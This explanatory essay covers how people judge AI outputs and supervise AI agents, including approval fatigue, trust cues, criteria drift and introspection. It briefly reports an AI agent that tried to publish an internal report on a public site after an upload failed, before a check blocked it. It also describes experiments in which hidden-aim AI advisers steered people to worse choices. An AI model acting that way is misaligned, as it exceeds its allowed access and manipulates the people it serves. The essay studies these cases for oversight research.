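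Participants without outcome feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accurate advisers did sway their answers more than inaccurate ones, but agreement had a larger effect. Another group heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Accuracy mattered most to this group, but they still gave some extra trust to advisers who agreed with them.

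The samples were small, and judging dots is very different from reviewing legal advice or computer code. But the arithmetic applies to any reviewer. A team that chooses between two AI systems by how often each matches its reviewers may pick the one less able to correct their mistakes.

### How Allegheny's workers studied their score

Reviewers can also try to work out how the system reaches its outputs, and trust it when its reasons seem to fit the case. Staff on Allegheny County's child abuse hotline have done this with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which they have used since 2016. The tool draws on public records and gives each report a score from 1 to 20. A high score means a high risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. A call screener looks at the score and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or more,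 the supervisor must follow an override procedure to avoid an investigation.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Most of them knew very little about how the tool worked. The county publishes technical documents about it online but deliberately told its staff little, because the tool's designers and administrators worried that workers who knew the details would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Training covered how to run the tool and view the result, which was only a number or a message that the case required a particular decision.

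The workers improvised by making a game of guessing what score a family would get and discussing surprising results across their open office. Some also ran the tool twice on the same report, once with a relative left out, to see how much that person's records changed the score. The researchers compared the workers' resulting beliefs with the model's documentation.

| What workers believed | How the model worked |
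|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | They did |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely true |
| Involvement with public services or the courts raises the score | Partly true. Juvenile probation and substance abuse raised it, neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and the model had stopped using welfare records in 2018 |
| More people on a report raise the score | Partly true. More parents, alleged perpetrators and victims raised it, but more children lowered it |
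| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | False since 2018 |

One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score. The screener then reran an old case to which someone had added allegations of neglect and drug abuse by a caregiver, and the score went up.

Leaving out a relative to see how the score changes is a sensible experiment, and better than drawing conclusions from whichever cases happen to come in. But it removes everything about that person, including their age, their records and their place in the head count, so it can't show which of these mattered. A single comparison is also weak evidence if the score can change for no visible reason. One supervisor saw a case's score drop from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the inputs. After experiences like this, some workers came to see the tool as unreliable.

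A more basic limit of the guessing game was that workers found out immediately whether they had predicted the score, but not whether the score was accurate for the child. With practice, someone could predict the tool's output very well and still not know when to trust it.

Some of the workers' rules were probably good. They discounted a high score that seemed to come from repeated reports if they thought feuding parents were reporting each other. They also had information that the tool lacked. One score seemed to be high because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Kawakami and colleagues think such knowledge may explain why workers in an earlier study often overrode wrong scores.

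Withholding the details did not entirely stop workers from adjusting their entries. One worker, who believed the type of allegation affected the score, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" if they might raise it unfairly. A worker who was wrong about the model could make similar adjustments and shift the score in a direction they did not intend.

However, some workers went along with scores they disagreed with. Workers knew that analysts met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode high scores, and one supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". They also had to justify each override in writing, which they found tedious, and they suspected that nobody used the justifications. The override rate in such an office is a poor measure of how much people trust the system.

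People's reports about themselves can also be misleading. One screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers later watched the same person switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, even though the score was below the level that made an investigation mandatory.

### Ignoring scores in the middle

Allegheny's workers found scores of about 10 to 14 hard to interpret and generally disregarded them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in Douglas County, Colorado, where caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores and passed over those in between. The study used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing cases, which are better evidence than interviews because they record what people said at work rather than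 how they described it later.

Ignoring middling scores is reasonable for a caseworker who already thinks the risk is moderate, since such a score adds little. But a middling score can be important to someone who expected an extreme one. A caseworker who believes that a child is in grave danger and then sees a 10 should at least ask why the records don't indicate the same danger, and won't do so if they ignore middling scores.

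When the caseworkers' decisions differed from the score, they said that the algorithm overemphasised past events and particular risk factors and did not account for the context. They were therefore unlikely to change a decision to fit the score, although Eiermann and colleagues found no resistance to algorithms in principle. Workers in Allegheny made similar complaints.

These criticisms may often be correct, but they can be made in almost every case, because every family has some history and some circumstances that the records leave out. They therefore can't show whether the caseworker or the score is right in a particular disagreement. A reviewer who always accepts them is back to using the agreement rule, trusting the score only when it confirms what they already think.

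### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents have to answer so many requests that they may "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider it a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it on purpose, or to hide harmful actions behind harmless-looking summaries.

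Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the harm goes beyond fatigue and that "oversight degrades the overseer". As the agent takes over the work, users get less practice and their skills decline. Because they watch rather than act, they also lose track of what the agent has done and why. Routine requests encourage quick judgments, and people find it hard to switch to careful reasoning when an unusual request appears. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar irony in industrial automation, where the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operators are for the rare moments when they have to step in.

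The personal rules that Mitchell and colleagues describe save a lot of effort. Experienced developers in one study they cite assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both rules fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because judging a web page is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out, and because agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They partly accept that better explanations and logs would help, but note that explanations can be wrong and that users seldom study them closely. Their evidence about agents is limited. Some of it is developers' accounts of losing focus, and the brain measurements they cite come from people who wrote essays with a chatbot.

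Anthropic has more direct evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That drop fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But even early in a session, about 83% approved the dangerous command, so fatigue from that session can't explain most of those approvals. Testers may have brought the habit of approving requests from their own work or failed to understand the command. They may also have cared less because the code wasn't theirs, in which case people would do better on their own machines.

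The 97% approval rate among ordinary users is weaker evidence, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous.

Users of Claude Code are much pickier about plans, and reject 39% of those they see. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions, similarly found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Many users may follow a rule of checking the plan and letting the steps go through.

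The rule of trusting an agent's steps after approving its plan fails when something goes wrong and the agent improvises. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt, but a user who had stopped reading the steps could easily have let it through.

Some people turn their rules into settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule to approve certain commands automatically. Many of these rules approve any command that starts a language interpreter, such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

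### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

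Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The technology news site The Decoder instead stressed that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since interruptions nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still had none.

Users' reasons for interrupting are only weak evidence that experienced users are guarding against harm. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. These interruptions show that people were following the work, but not that they would notice a dangerous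 command.

The comparison also can't show how much any one person changed. It covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so only very heavy users could have reached 750 sessions, and they may have been more trusting from the start. At the time, Claude Code asked about each action by default, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people found the setting they wanted.

Expertise in the task, as opposed to practice with the tool, also leads people to delegate more work. In Anthropic's June 2026 study, each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output on average, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts, who are best qualified to judge an agent's work, therefore have more of it to check after each instruction.

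Automated checks now spare many users most of these decisions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, reports that only about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode interrupt the user. Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue. But if Mitchell and colleagues are right about lost practice, people may also be less prepared to judge the requests that still reach them.

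## Rules for deciding whether an answer is good

Reviewers who grade answers have to judge each one separately, while a rule about when to trust a system can cover thousands of outputs at once. Reviewers who know the subject or have time to look things up can check an answer's substance. The rest have to go by things anyone can see, such as how long the answer is and how sure it sounds.

### Why reviewers fall back on the surface

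Most people can barely tell a right answer from a wrong one by reading it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about medicine, gardening and mathematics. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Participants also thought the incorrect answers contained almost as much of the information they needed to judge accuracy as the correct ones. They cared about accuracy, because their trust fell sharply when they learned that an answer was wrong.

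Surface cues such as length, polish and references are some evidence that a human writer took care, because they take work to produce. A language model can produce them just as easily for a wrong answer, so they are probably less valid for AI outputs than for the human writing on which people learned them.

The French government runs a site where the public compares chatbot answers. Its operators warn in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully, or may judge by length, tone or formatting. They also cite evidence that the opening of an answer disproportionately influences votes.

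*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used software to search seven sets of human preferences for features that predict people's choices, without deciding in advance what to look for. A few features that a person could name accounted for most of the preference signal.

### Length

The best recent figures on length come from public sites where people compare answers from two anonymous models. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. It analyzed them with the formula that reward models use to turn scores into probabilities, plus a term for the difference in length. A coefficient of 0 on that term means that votes are unrelated to length, and a higher coefficient means that longer answers win more often. The last column of this table shows what each coefficient implies for two otherwise equal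 answers that differ by one standard unit of length.

| Site | Length coefficient | Chance that the longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Search Arena, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Vision Arena | 0.27 | 57% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| Search Arena, simple factual questions | 0.156 | 54% |
| SciArena | 0.141 | 54% |

The SciArena figure comes from *SciArena* (2025), which describes a site where researchers compare answers to scientific questions. Its creators take the low coefficient as a sign that expert votes are more reliable.

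We can't tell from these figures whether voters like length itself or the extra content that usually comes with it. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes and controlled for the amount of content unique to each answer. Length then had no clear effect, while answers with more unique content won more often. This suggests that SciArena's voters were mostly rewarding content. Length did have a large effect in a second dataset of only 169 comparisons.

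Longer answers can mislead people even when they have no second answer to compare. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found in experiments that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were likely to be correct.

### Fluency and confidence

Fluency is hard to study on its own because nearly all current models write fluently, so two answers seldom differ in it. The nearest recent measurement is for jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from data that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time.

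That small preference may be for the real expertise that tends to come with jargon in ordinary answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues also had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and asked people to choose between versions that were otherwise similar. Jargon was less popular in this test than in the training data. Across the five features tested (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), people on average leaned slightly against the exaggerated version.

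Confident wording has a clearer effect. In the experiments on explanations, people's confidence in an answer rose as the model's wording went from "I am not sure" to "somewhat sure" to high certainty. This is reasonable if the wording matches how often the model is right. But *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on models that sound surer than they should, in English and other languages.

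A model can also seem convincing because it gives reasons. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, 17.2% of participants' own answers were correct, a lower share than when it gave a wrong answer without an explanation.

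### Formatting and citations

Formatting has one of the largest measured effects. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The preference was even stronger in the controlled rewrites, so people can't be choosing lists only because better answers happen to contain them.

Whether it is a mistake to prefer formatted answers depends on the reader's needs, since a list can be easier to use. A small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared formatted answers with plain prose on 30 pairs. One annotator chose the formatted version 63% of the time, but choosing at random would produce a share at least that high about one time in ten. Most of the AI judges in the study preferred formatting more strongly than people did.

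Citations are a more worrying cue because they look like evidence. Search Arena's users favoured answers with more of them (a coefficient of 0.209). Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check, for roughly 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Voters rewarded citations that supported the claim (0.285) and irrelevant ones (0.273) almost equally.

Those are correlations, and popular answers may have had more citations of every kind. But *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in an experiment where people saw chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to check, so they may already have been distrustful.

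Researchers seem to use citations differently. SciArena's voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. Hou and colleagues found that these voters slightly preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. The voters knew the field and had access to the sources, so they had less need to count references. In the smaller dataset, researchers also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, which a reader can check without opening the sources.

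### What people look for in AI-written text

It is hard to say how valid these cues are, because people often disagree about which response is better. Cues for judging whether a person or a model wrote a text are easier to test, because researchers can compare them with the true answer.

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) report six experiments, with 4,600 participants, on whether people can tell AI-written text from human-written text. They collected personal profiles from real job, dating and holiday rental websites and trained language models to write similar ones. In the three main experiments, participants identified the author correctly only 50–52% of the time, about as well as by guessing. Paying some participants for correct answers and telling others immediately whether each answer was right did not noticeably improve their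 accuracy.

The guesses still matched each other slightly more often than chance would predict, which means participants shared some rules, as did the clinicians who agreed about odd eyes in drawings. When asked to explain a judgment, participants most often mentioned content, then grammar and tone. Since people don't always know why they decided something, Jakesch and colleagues also measured which features of the profiles correlated with participants' judgments and which correlated with the actual author.

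| Feature of the profile | What participants tended to think | What it really indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical errors | AI | Human |
| Long words or rare word pairs | AI | Human |
| First-person language or family topics | Human | Neither |
| Greater length or a focus on past events | Human | Neither |

Participants gave too little weight to two good cues, nonsensical content and repetition. Repetition raised the odds that AI had written a profile by 47%, but raised the odds that participants thought so by only 8%. A rule that used only these two cues, flagging a profile as AI if other readers had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive, was right 58.8% of the time, more often than participants were.

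Bad rules that many people share are also easy to exploit, and models can learn to exploit them. When Jakesch and colleagues selected AI-written profiles for features that people associate with human writing, participants judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

### What frequent users do differently

Some people are very good at spotting AI-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid freelancers to read English magazine and news articles, half of them written by AI, and to judge who wrote each one and explain why. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Five people who often used it for writing caught 93% of the AI articles in the same batch and wrongly flagged about 4%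 of the human ones, though both groups felt sure of their answers.

The inexperienced readers relied on general ideas about how a machine writes. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences, though the human articles contained more grammatical errors. The frequent users knew which words the models of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed vague, optimistic endings, and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same.

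Russell and colleagues gave neither group any training or feedback. But people who use AI to write or edit for a living know which text came from the model, so they had probably learned from many cases with known answers. The participants in Jakesch's feedback experiment had only one short session. Reviewers who judge whether answers are true seldom get that much feedback.

The five frequent users then judged 240 more articles, including some from other models and some that the researchers had altered to avoid detection. A majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of all 300 articles. Individually they made many more mistakes, but they looked for different things. One noticed that AI articles kept using the names Emily and Sarah, another judged how natural the quotations sounded, and a third focused on how the article flowed. If their mistakes were independent, their individual error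 rates would lead to one or two wrong majority votes in 300, which is close to what happened. Differences between personal rules can therefore be useful if several people judge each case.

Even a good reviewer's rules can fail when the model changes. One of the five readers had caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches. Then the researchers switched to o1-pro, an OpenAI model that used more contractions and slang. This reader took informality as a sign of a human author and caught only five of the 30 articles. For the last batch, the researchers told o1-pro which signs of AI to avoid, and the reader caught none.

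The study is small, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because their backgrounds were similar to that of the first, who had done very well. The list of telltale words is also old now. But both groups read the same 60 articles, so differences in the texts can't explain the gap between the groups.

### Criteria drift

Reviewers also revise their rules as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade the outputs of a model that was asked to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen used their grades to choose automatic checks for the rest.

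Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of their criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift." Participants both added criteria when they met a kind of mistake they hadn't expected and reinterpreted criteria they already had.

Two participants began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of them also admitted to giving bad grades to outputs that didn't seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

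Some changes to the rules during grading come from learning, since nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. Relaxing a rule because the model keeps breaking it is different, because the standard then depends on how good the model is. In either case, the early and late grades follow different rules unless the reviewer goes back over the early answers, as several participants did.

A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour can't show how common criteria drift is, but tool builders have taken it seriously. *RubricCraft* (2026), on writing criteria for automatic graders, treats EvalGen as its closest precedent. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool that derives scoring criteria from the outputs instead of asking users to state them first. The paper argues that deriving criteria isn't enough, because a scoring rule also has to work for every case and explain why one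 output deserves a higher score than another.

### How the order of cases changes the standard

If reviewers adjust their standards to the cases they see, the order of those cases can matter. Suppose Ana and Ben grade the same ten answers, each of which has five citations. Both start by requiring all five citations to support the text. Both worry about being too strict, so each lowers the requirement by one citation after rejecting two answers in a row.

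| Case | Ana: sound citations | Ana requires | Ana's verdict | Ben: sound citations | Ben requires | Ben's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Accept | 4 | 5 | Reject |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | Reject | 3 | 5 | Reject |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Accept | 4 | 4 | Accept |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | Reject | 2 | 4 | Reject |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Accept | 3 | 4 | Reject |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | Reject | 5 | 3 | Accept |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | Accept | 5 | 3 | Accept |
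| 8 | 2 | 5 | Reject | 5 | 3 | Accept |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | Accept | 5 | 3 | Accept |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | Reject | 5 | 3 | Accept |

Ana never sees two bad answers in a row and still requires five sound citations at the end, while Ben now requires only three. If the next answer has three, Ana will reject it and Ben will accept it, although they started with the same rule and saw the same answers. Ben has also rejected one answer with four sound citations and accepted another. The five perfect answers at the end don't lead him to correct his standard, because they would pass under either one.

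Shuffling the answers wouldn't protect the original standard. Only about 2% of the possible orders keep the five flawed answers apart, so nearly everyone who graded this way would end up more lenient than Ana.

There is evidence that earlier cases affect real reviewers, though not through such a neat rule. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) found in three datasets that a label could depend on the items before it. A poor item could lower or raise the next score. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that an annotator who had just scored several highly subjective texts noticed a tendency to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they might otherwise have received. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which may explain some of their disagreements.

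The order of questions about a single case can also affect the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites earlier work in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, but 39.3% when asked about offensive language first.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, found less evidence of order effects among experts. They asked 63 researchers to rate seven research ideas and then, usually about three weeks later, a second set of seven. They included one idea in both sets without telling the participants. Neither its position nor the quality of the ideas before it had a clear effect on its rating, though the study could have missed a modest effect because each person had only one repeated idea.

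Individual researchers were still inconsistent. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's two ratings of the same idea had to differ by more than about 4.4 points to clearly exceed ordinary noise. Despite the paper's title, average scores did not clearly rise or fall, and the weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed about the same. These researchers were experienced and had eight written criteria. Criteria drift may be strongest when reviewers are new to a task and have to work out the criteria themselves.

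### Gaps in written guidelines

Written criteria help only if everyone reads them the same way. All nine of Shankar's participants had a criterion that the model's output should contain no hashtags. If a tweet included "#Nike", one participant thought the model should leave Nike out, because it appeared only as a hashtag. Another wanted the model to list Nike without the # symbol.

Both participants would reject the output "#Nike", so they might not discover for some time that their rules differed. They would disagree if the model wrote "Nike" or left the company out. EvalGen's automatic check looked for the # symbol, so it matched only one participant's rule. A third participant noticed the problem only after seeing outputs of both kinds, and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

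An extra sentence in the instructions would close that gap, but reviewers can also replace a criterion with something easier to judge. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) judged chatbot answers on separate criteria, including whether an answer was up to date and whether it was useful. Some judged how up to date an answer was by its depth, and its usefulness by whether it stayed on topic or seemed credible. Overall, they reduced the criteria to a few general impressions and relied on length and the number of references. Even after the task was simplified in a later round, evaluators had different personal thresholds for what was good enough.

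## Finding a reviewer's rule and testing whether it works

Asking reviewers is the easiest way to find out what rules they use, but a team also has to study what they accept and reject, because people leave out things that influenced them and name things that didn't.

### What people leave out of their explanations

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom*, a randomised trial of how far experts follow an AI agent on questions with more than one reasonable answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 analysts data on a fictional farming cooperative that paid for an advisory programme. Working with Claude Code, the analysts had to estimate how much the programme had raised productivity and recommend whether to expand or end it.

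*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices involved in the analysis, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and another was whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

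The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. Even analysts who had already chosen the other option switched to the agent's in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, but their explanations usually left out the agent's part in them. Although 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. These answers would probably have passed as careful work in a labelling project that requires a written reason for every verdict.

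The analysts may have been aware of the agent's influence. Someone who finds an argument convincing can give it as their reason without saying where they heard it. More than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and they may have been partly right. A separate coin flip decided which recommendation the agent favoured, and this changed the analysts' choice by only 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the agent had already influenced the four choices that led to the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

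The trial used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. An ordinary agent also has no orders to take sides, though it may still have preferences, since an agent without such orders picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. Following the agent also had benefits, as IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it.

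Asking people whether an AI served them well doesn't reveal much either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, such as a fitness tracker that locks the buyer into a subscription. These advisers raised the odds roughly five- to eightfold that people preferred a worse option. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants still called one kind of misleading adviser helpful, and 79% said the same of the other kind.

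### Why people misreport their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case against trusting people's accounts of their own judgments. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

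People also report influences that had no effect. Some students read a novel extract with a passage about a baby's messy crib, and others read it without the passage. The two versions had the same emotional impact on average, but 86% of those who read the passage said it made the extract more powerful.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the process behind it. These explanations are therefore accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If this is right, a reviewer will readily say that citations mattered, whether or not they did, but is unlikely to mention which side of the screen an answer was on.

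Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They were also about as bad at predicting what would influence the participants as the participants were at reporting it.

In the main reply, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that many of the studies had asked questions people couldn't answer from memory. People can report what they are attending to, at the time or shortly afterwards, but they can't remember a comparison they never made, such as how they would have chosen if the stockings had been in another order. Many of the questions also came too late or asked for a general summary, so people answered by theorising.

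Specific, immediate questions get better answers. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which participants stated their rule on each trial. The participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Both sides would expect the shoppers to miss the effect of position, but they disagree about how much such failures reveal about judgment in general. Ericsson and Simon's argument supports asking reviewers "what did you notice in this answer?" right after their verdict, or having them think aloud, a method also used to study how people read AI explanations. Finding out whether reviewers would have accepted the answer without the citation takes an experiment. Practice also makes mental steps automatic and harder to report, so the most experienced reviewers may give the least complete accounts.

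Recent evidence suggests that people know more about their own rules than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the participants' choices.

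The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who saw all the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy were worse at working out the weights, so the choosers weren't just inferring their rules from their own behaviour. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

But the task made accurate reports easier. Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the table named every attribute. A reviewer reading a page of prose has no such table. About half of those who chose homes used a single attribute, which is easy to remember, although the others also reported their choices well. The study couldn't detect cues outside the table, such as a preference for the option on the right.

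Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and it was no higher among people who considered themselves insightful. So a reviewer's confidence in their own explanation is a poor reason to believe it.

A team can test a reviewer's stated rule by giving it to a colleague in writing and counting how many of the reviewer's verdicts the colleague can reproduce from the rule alone. Ericsson and Simon describe a similar experiment, in which people sorted items and wrote down the rule they were using. A week later, the same people sorted the items again from their written rules, and so did strangers. People's second sorts were closer to the strangers' sorts than to their own first sorts, which suggests that they had originally used some information they didn't write down.

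### Working out the rule from decisions

Judgment analysis estimates a reviewer's rule from their verdicts. It comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose "lens model" puts the task on one side, the person's judgment on the other, and the cues between them. The Brunswik Society (2025) explains that understanding a judgment requires studying both sides. Kenneth Hammond applied Brunswik's ideas to clinical judgment in the 1950s, and researchers have since used them to study judgments ranging from weather forecasts to medical diagnoses.

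For AI outputs, the procedure could go as follows.

1. List the cues that reviewers might be using. Interviews are useful here, even if people are wrong about which cues matter.
2. Take a random sample of outputs from the reviewers' ordinary work. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed a large number of choices, and settled on 100 per person for nine attributes.
3. Have someone who doesn't know the verdicts record the cues in each output.
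4. Have each reviewer judge all the outputs alone, preferably on a scale.
5. Use regression to find the weights that best predict that reviewer's ratings from the cues.
6. Check how well those weights predict the same reviewer's ratings of new outputs.

For ratings, the regression in step 5 has the form:

rating = b₀ + b₁·(has a citation) + b₂·(length) + … + error

Each b is the change in the rating that goes with a one-unit change in that cue when the other cues stay the same. For accept-or-reject verdicts, researchers usually use logistic regression, which replaces the rating with the log of the odds of acceptance. A weight of 1.1 on citations would then mean that a citation triples the odds, raising a 50% chance of acceptance to 75%.

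Step 6 guards against finding a false rule when there are many features and few cases. If a reviewer rates 100 outputs at random, a regression on 20 irrelevant cues will still seem to explain about 20% of the variation in the ratings, but the apparent rule will fail on new outputs.

Judgment analysis can show which cues correlate with a reviewer's verdicts and how reviewers differ, including in ways they can't describe, but not whether a cue caused a verdict. For example, if longer answers tend to have more citations, the regression may not separate the effect of length from that of citations.

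A careful reviewer can also seem to have a rule they don't use. Suppose a reviewer ignores citations and checks every claim, accepting 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 75% of the answers with a citation are right, but only 50% of those without, this reviewer will accept 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. A regression on citations would show a clear preference for cited answers. Where the right answers are known, adding correctness to the regression helps avoid this mistake.

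The equation also assumes that people add up weighted cues. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, this best described only 40% of participants, while the rest used shortcuts such as deciding on a single attribute. A rule like "reject medical answers without a citation" needs an extra term for the combination of topic and citation. And if a reviewer changes their standard halfway through, the regression will average the old and new rules into one the reviewer may never have used.

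### Telling a bad rule from an inconsistent one

A reviewer can do badly because they follow the wrong rule or because they follow a good one erratically. If the right answers are known, a second regression can predict them from the same cues. The lens model equation then divides the reviewer's accuracy into parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Accuracy: the correlation between the reviewer's ratings and the true quality of the outputs |
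| Re | Predictability of the task: the correlation between true quality and the best prediction of it from the cues |
| Rs | Consistency: the correlation between the reviewer's ratings and the best prediction of them from the cues |
| G | Match: the correlation between those two predictions, which is high if the reviewer weights the cues in the right proportions |
| C | Extra knowledge: the correlation between what the cues fail to predict about true quality and what they fail to predict about the ratings |

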